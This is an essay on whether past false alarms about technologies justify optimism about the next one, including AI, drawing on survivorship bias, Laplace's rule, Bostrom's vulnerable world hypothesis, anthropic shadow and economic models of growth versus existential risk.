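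A podcast about inventions we have come to love would leave out products such as Radithor and thalidomide. Radithor was a tonic of radium dissolved in water that an American company sold in the 1920s. The industrialist Eben Byers drank about 1,400 bottles and died in 1932, after the radium had destroyed much of his jaw. Thalidomide was marketed in West Germany from 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription, and the manufacturer withdrew it four years later. Doctors now use it for some cancers under strict controls, but it is no longer sold as an over-the-counter sedative.

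This bias can be large. Suppose critics warn about 100 technologies, of which 70 prove harmless and 30 harmful. People later abandon 25 of the harmful ones, and 5 of the harmless ones because something better comes along. Of the 70 still in use, 65 are harmless, so anyone who looks only at familiar technologies will conclude that 93% of the warnings were wrong, when the true figure is 70%. Someone who studies only famous disasters will make the opposite mistake and conclude that every warning was right.

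### Warnings that people heeded

A warning can also look mistaken because people heeded it and prevented the harm. We know that Frances Kelsey was right to keep thalidomide off the American market only because other countries allowed its sale. If every country had blocked it, nobody would have learned what the drug does to unborn babies, and people might now think Kelsey was wrong to delay a useful sedative.

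Other cases lack such a clear comparison. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different species, in case they created dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safety rules, which the US government largely relaxed once the work seemed safe. No disaster followed, perhaps because the rules prevented one or perhaps because there was never much danger.

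The European Environment Agency mentions another possible false alarm, the fear that the "millennium bug" would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and engineers found and fixed many real faults. But countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. The warning about the ozone layer is easier to judge, because scientists could measure the damage while it was happening. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers.

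### Sorting the cases

A complete record would cover four kinds of technology:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Leaded petrol, asbestos | Bicycles, novels |
| **Nobody warned** | CFCs when first sold | Zips, paper clips |

The examples in Pessimists Archive belong in the top right of the table, and most of those in the *Late lessons* reports belong in the top left. Neither collection has many examples for the bottom row. Heeded warnings are hard to place, because a technology that would have done great harm can look as harmless as the bicycle once people have acted on the warning.

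We can't judge how seriously to take a warning without knowing how often technologies that nobody warned about prove harmful. Suppose 20% of the technologies that people warn about prove harmful, compared with 2% of the rest. Four out of five warnings would then be false, and someone could compile a long list of them. Even so, a technology that somebody had warned about would be ten times as likely to be harmful as one that nobody had.

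### What a fair test would need

A researcher would first have to choose the technologies without knowing how they turned out, for instance by listing every new product in a science magazine from 1950. Each warning would need a date, to show that it came before the evidence of harm. Finally, the researcher would have to define harm in advance, for instance as years of healthy life lost, and decide whether to subtract the benefits.

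An accurate warning can still lead to bad decisions if it gives only the relative risk. In 1995 British officials announced that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) cite an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. Buterin is still right that contraception has done more good than harm, despite this side effect.

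Nobody seems to have run a test that meets all three conditions. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest in a 2004 book that Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes. He examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had listed in 1977, before scientists had settled many of them. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. With so few cases, the underlying share of valid warnings could easily be from 40% to 75%, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero.

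Mazur's study leaves the bottom row of the table empty because Lawless listed only technologies that had already caused alarm. It also counts a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, however large the technology's benefits were. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists X-rays among the cases, and hardly anyone would want to give them up.

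Mazur also looked for ways to recognise a true warning early. The amount of news coverage did not help to distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Henderson's warning about leaded petrol predates Mazur's cases but fits the pattern, since he was a Yale physiologist who had studied poisonous gases for years.

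## What the past record implies about the next technology

None of the 31 controversies that Mazur sorted into true and false alarms concerned a disaster that could have ended civilisation. Technology has never caused one, so nobody can count how often warnings about such disasters come true. Buterin advised looking at the slope of history. We can find out how much that slope reveals about a catastrophe by treating each past technology as a successful trial and asking what a run of successes implies about the next trial.

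### A rule for things that have never happened

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, can be used to estimate the risk from the next technology. Suppose every major technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, and that we start out thinking every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If s of the first n technologies caused a catastrophe, the chance that the next one will is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 major technologies and no catastrophes, the estimated risk from the next one is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. After 100, it is 1 in 102, or about 1%.

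The record can also rule out some levels of risk without any prior assumption about p, the risk that each technology carries. The chance of n safe technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 14% after 20 safe technologies and about 3% after 100. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but 20 successes are weak evidence of that. If every technology carried a 10% risk, a run of 20 safe ones would still happen about one time in eight.

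Laplace's rule depends heavily on the starting assumption. Before anyone has invented anything, it gives the first technology a 50% chance of ending civilisation, which is absurd. Someone else might start at 1 in 1,000 and be about as confident as if they had already seen nearly 1,000 safe technologies. Seeing 20 more would move their estimate only to 1 in 1,020, so it would still come almost entirely from what they believed beforehand.

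Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1, and added that anyone who understood astronomy should be much more confident. The rule is for cases where we know only how often something has happened. We know more than that about most inventions. For example, we don't need statistics to see that a better bicycle lock won't kill everyone.

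The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, that they are independent and that each trial is over, none of which is quite true of technology. Rockets, computers and nuclear warheads are most dangerous in combination, so counting them as three separate successes is too generous. Nuclear weapons are only 81 years old, and after several near-launches it would be premature to call them a success. It is also unclear what counts as a trial, and the estimate depends on the choice. If we counted each of the more than 12 million patents the United States has granted, the risk from the next technology would look negligible, but it would be one in five if we counted only farming, industry and computing.

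Quillette makes a similar complaint about house prices. Before the 2008 crisis, forecasting models left out the possibility of a collapse because their data did not contain one. American house prices had fallen sharply in the early 1930s, so a longer data series would have helped, but no such series exists for human extinction.

### When a good average is not enough

A technology that is very likely to do good can still be a bad gamble if the possible loss is large enough. If it brings a benefit b with probability 1 − p and a loss L with probability p, the expected result is positive only when p is below b/(b + L).

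Suppose a technology would give everyone alive one more year of healthy life, but might kill them all instead. If people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, the gamble breaks even at a risk of 1 in 41, or 2.4%. If we also count 100 billion future people who would each have lived 70 years, it breaks even at about 0.1%. Even after 100 safe technologies, we couldn't rule out a risk of 3%, so we couldn't decide from the historical record alone whether to take either gamble.

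As L grows without limit, the acceptable risk shrinks to zero. Any chance of extinction would then outweigh any benefit. That would rule out nearly every choice, including doing nothing, because humanity could still destroy itself if it stopped inventing.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations often overstate the loss because they add up risk over very long periods, ignore other dangers and neglect how populations change. For example, if humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from other causes, it will last about 1,000 years on average, however safe the new technology is. The loss is then enormous but finite. People who think the world is very dangerous should therefore put a lower value on removing any single danger, unless they expect the others to fade.

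### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom agrees with Buterin that the overall effect so far has been "overwhelmingly positive". But people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks they have avoided a black one because they "have just been lucky", not because they have been wise.

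Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Building a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Nobody knew this in 1933, and it was not the result of any policy. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Sooner or later students would have worked out the method, and a few people would have used it.

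Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every country's cooperation, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

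Some black balls would cause catastrophe even if nobody intended harm. Physicists working on the first atomic bombs worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report written in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, concluded that this was unreasonable to expect, but still called further work "highly desirable". The conclusion was right, but in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

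Experts disagree about how lucky we were to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

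### Is invention really a lottery?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He points out that luck is hard to prove and that inventors do not draw at random. Engineers develop each technology step by step from existing ones, so he thinks experts could map the possible paths, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. People could then identify the black balls and avoid developing those technologies.

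Such a map might help with dangers that require a large industry, but it would be hazardous for anything one person could build, because it would show that person where to look. Szilard faced the same problem. Ćirković also wants to reduce the number of people who would use such knowledge. He suggests that totalitarian rule creates many of them, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in a Cixin Liu novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it.

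His objection weakens Laplace's calculation. If people choose what to develop, their safety so far may partly reflect good choices, and it will continue only if they keep choosing well. The share of inventions that are dangerous may also change over time. The wheel and the printing press could not have killed everyone however badly people used them, so their safety is almost no evidence about inventions that could.

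Critics also dispute Bostrom's remedies. He argues that only constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government could protect civilisation against every kind of black ball. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes for argument's sake that the urn contains a black ball, but doubts that state surveillance would help. Bostrom admits that such a system could make it easy for a government to become totalitarian. He also suggests smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials, monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters. These fit defensive accelerationism much better, because most protect people without putting a single authority in charge.

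### The anthropic shadow

If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to write its history. Any observers who look back will therefore find that their species has survived, whether technology is safe or deadly. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 article. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists the article and several replies.

The effect can also hide disasters that only usually kill everyone. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving it. With P as the chance of the disaster and Q as the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving worlds that have been through one is:

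PQ/(PQ + 1 − P) = 0.05/0.55, or about 9%

People in those worlds who estimated the risk by counting past disasters would get 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive the disaster, they would count none, however high the true risk. On this view, the 20 or 100 technologies that didn't kill everyone provide no evidence about the risk of extinction, so we can't use Laplace's rule.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that the historical record isn't biased the way a survey of survivors is, because our own survival is also evidence. We were more likely to survive if the risk was low, so our survival should lower our estimate of the risk.

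Something can be evidence even if nobody could have observed the alternative. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner would be wise to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him.

These views give very different estimates of the risk. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that major technologies carry no risk of extinction or that each carries a 10% risk. On Thomas's view, surviving 20 technologies lowers the probability of the 10% case from 50% to about 11%. If the anthropic shadow hides all evidence about the risk, that probability stays at 50%.

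Thomas has the better argument, but it only brings us back to the weak limits that Laplace's rule provides. The anthropic shadow also matters much less for disasters that leave many survivors. If a technology had killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, billions of people would remember it.

### What a year of science is worth

Economists have tried to weigh the benefits of progress against the risk of catastrophe. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year. Science makes later generations richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils" in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

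Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduces the model with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild:

1. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%. On Clancy's scale, this makes the grandchild's life 0.125% better.
2. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years a year, and Clancy credits science with 56% of that. The extra 0.19 years makes the grandchild's life about 0.26% better.
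3. The year of science also means that the dangerous period begins a year earlier, which adds a risk d that the child will die. That would cost two lives, because the grandchild would never be born.
4. The benefits equal the costs when 2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d is about 0.2%.

In the full models, which cover the whole population, the break-even risk is 0.13–0.15% a year. Clancy compares this with results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run dangers and made forecasts. About half were superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists.

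| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per year | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Extra risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Future value at which pausing science is better, in years of today's world welfare | 19,000–91,000 | 95–472 |

If engineered pandemics can kill people but not end civilisation, science is an excellent investment under both groups' forecasts. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

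Extinction changes the answer because it destroys the whole future. In the same model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare if the superforecasters are right. A 1 in 625,000 chance of losing a future worth 19,000 years of that welfare is an expected loss of about the same size. By the specialists' figures, the risk outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than about a century of present welfare, and most people would probably value it more highly than that.

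Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the biosecurity specialists, of whom there were only 14. The participants who best predicted what others would say tended to give lower risk estimates. People who worried about pandemics also gave higher odds for unrelated disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe.

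These are reasonable arguments, though predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting pandemics. At least one result from the tournament should also make us cautious about superforecasters. They expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, while the specialists expected it in about 2030. AI reached it in 2025.

Clancy gives the specialists a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger. Multiplying 25% by 50% and by 50% again gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because the losses in that 6% of cases could exceed the gains in all the others. He advises treating faster science and reducing its dangers as separate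 goals, and pursuing both.

Buterin's programme requires people to speed up some technologies more than others, which may be hard. Clancy quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought any such separation would break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years' head start for protective technology could still be very valuable.

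### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studies a starker choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T).

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. Continuing to develop the technology is worthwhile while this ratio is less than the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra car or holiday adds less to a life that is already comfortable, so at some point they should stop.

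The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should continue for 40 years. It would have a one in three chance of dying out in that time, and people would be 55 times richer if it survived. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with Jones's curvature parameter at 2 instead of 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a 4.4% risk of extinction. Economists use both values, so we can't use this model to determine which risks are acceptable. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should never start under either value.

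Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if the technology also makes them live longer. A person who expects 40 more years and cares only about length of life would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death if surviving meant 80 more years. But people who are not yet born bear part of the risk, so a society that cares about them should be more careful than that person.

### Why going faster might be safer

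Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question whether growth and survival really conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If the risk at technology level A is δ(A), and technology advances at speed Ȧ, the total risk is:

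∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The chance of surviving forever is e raised to the negative of this total. Speed appears in the denominator, so a faster society spends less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity must pass through three stages with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% before it becomes safe. If each stage lasts 50 years, the yearly risks add up to 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe is about 22%. If each lasts 25 years, the chance is about 12%. Moving faster lowers the overall risk, though people living through it might think acceleration was a mistake because the danger rises sooner. A society that stops at any of these stages will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, because even a small yearly risk accumulates if it never ends.

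Speeding up helps only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add to their model a government that can give up some consumption for safety. While people are poor, they prefer consumption. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on protection. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution do in the environmental Kuznets curve.

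They also explain when faster growth would be more dangerous. If research speeds up but safety measures don't improve any faster, acceleration can turn a survivable future into certain disaster. The effect of speed also depends on whether the danger comes from possessing a technology or from the experiments that lead to it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing them is safer. Speed does add to the danger if running many experiments at once makes each one riskier.

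2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, summarises the theory as "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth can increase the risk from experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a newer version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a case against stopping altogether, but it doesn't mean that faster growth is always safer. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject because he runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

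Clancy reaches a different conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely because they make different assumptions about how the danger ends. In Clancy's main model, something unrelated to the pace of science ends it, so starting the dangerous period a year early adds a year of risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress brings both the danger and the cure forward. Clancy finds some evidence for a cure. American spending on infectious disease research jumped after AIDS appeared, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid. But this kind of response depends on researchers surviving the disaster.

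Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models support speeding up protective technology more clearly than speeding up all technology. The two accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer viruses may well reduce the danger more than changing the pace of all research. Buterin recommends something close to this.

### What to compare AI with

Any estimate for AI depends on its reference class, the past cases we compare it with. A 50-year-old smoker belongs to the class of 50-year-olds and to the class of smokers, and a life insurer would estimate a different risk of death from each. The insurer has thousands of deaths to learn from in both. With a new kind of technology there are so few cases that the choice of class largely determines the answer:

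| Class | Catastrophes so far | Laplace's estimate for the next case | Highest risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major technologies, counted broadly | 0 of 100 | 1% | 3% |
| Major technologies, counted narrowly | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| Nuclear and biological weapons | 0 of 2 | 25% | 78% |
| A species overtaken by a more intelligent one | 1 of 1 | 67% | 100% |

The bottom rows show that we can learn almost nothing from a class with one or two members, so they are not serious estimates of how dangerous AI is.

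Buterin contrasts AI with inventions such as the wheel and the printing press, according to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023). In his 2023 essay, he calls it a new type of mind that could overtake ours, and places it in a much smaller class with humans overtaking apes, the origin of life and perhaps the industrial revolution. He also argues that even a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the worst climate change would leave some people to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody.

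This is a sensible place to draw a line, because people have nearly always made technology safer by learning from accidents. The line isn't completely sharp, though. The tournament's forecasters gave engineered pandemics a small chance of killing everyone. And if the industrial revolution belongs in the small class, it is also part of the record that supports optimism.

In his November 2026 essay, Buterin describes two schools of thought about AI. People in the first expect a technological revolution as big as the industrial revolution or the internet, so they want everyone to share in it instead of a small group in one country controlling it. People in the second expect AI that could destroy the world, perhaps within three years, and are horrified that companies are still building it. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his own views.

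In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are closer to the first school. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

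The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900 and about half by 1920. Factories had to change their buildings and working methods before they gained much from the motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have years to notice problems and write rules. But slow adoption protects only against harms that grow with use. A single dangerous system could do great damage before most businesses had learned to use AI well.

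Some people reject any exception for AI. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive most other progress. It argues that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. Farming, for example, ended whole hunter-gatherer cultures, yet humanity continued. The essay accepts that AI might even replace humans, but says this need not end everything valuable.

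This argument makes AI look less unusual, but it also makes the historical record look much worse. If the destruction of a whole society counts as a catastrophe, technology has caused many. Bostrom says that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. It is inconsistent to count farming and ocean travel as safe cases when calculating the odds, and then cite the peoples they destroyed as proof that such losses are normal.

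The policy that history supports depends on which class AI belongs to. If AI is an ordinary technology, the record justifies a presumption in its favour, and developers can release it and fix problems as they appear. If it is another industrial revolution, the long-run gains may be very large, but the slow wage growth and colonial conquests of the nineteenth century are a reason to plan for the people who could lose. If it belongs with the rise of a new species, the record of technology is no reason to expect AI to turn out either well or badly, so it supports neither speed nor delay, and people have to judge AI from evidence about AI itself.

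### Nielsen's wiser optimism

Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down, but he explains past success differently. He credits what he calls a governance feedback loop, in which people responded to new dangers from technology with treaties, taxes, safety rules and cleaner substitutes, and generally responded more strongly to worse threats. On this account, optimism about the next technology should depend on whether the loop will work for it. Nielsen sees Buterin's programme as a welcome attempt to strengthen the loop.

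Nielsen also wants to make safety more profitable. Companies tend to supply too little of it because much of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers. For instance, the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, presumably because more companies would then have prepared for the next pandemic. He also suggests taxing AI companies for the harms their products cause. Buterin's appeal to builders relies mostly on their values, which may not be enough when a more dangerous product earns more money.

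Deciding what to reward would still be hard, because the same technology can often protect or threaten. Governments have described nuclear weapons as defensive, and a country could do great harm by withholding a vaccine. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interests a technology serves, though he admits people can be sincerely wrong about that too.

His most serious doubt is about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make if we knew how. He finds defensive accelerationism very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main long-term problem, because neither governments nor better defences could control them. He thinks the only sensible protection would be never to discover them. Researchers would have to recognise a dangerous line of work early enough to abandon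 it, and persuade others to do the same without revealing what they had nearly found.
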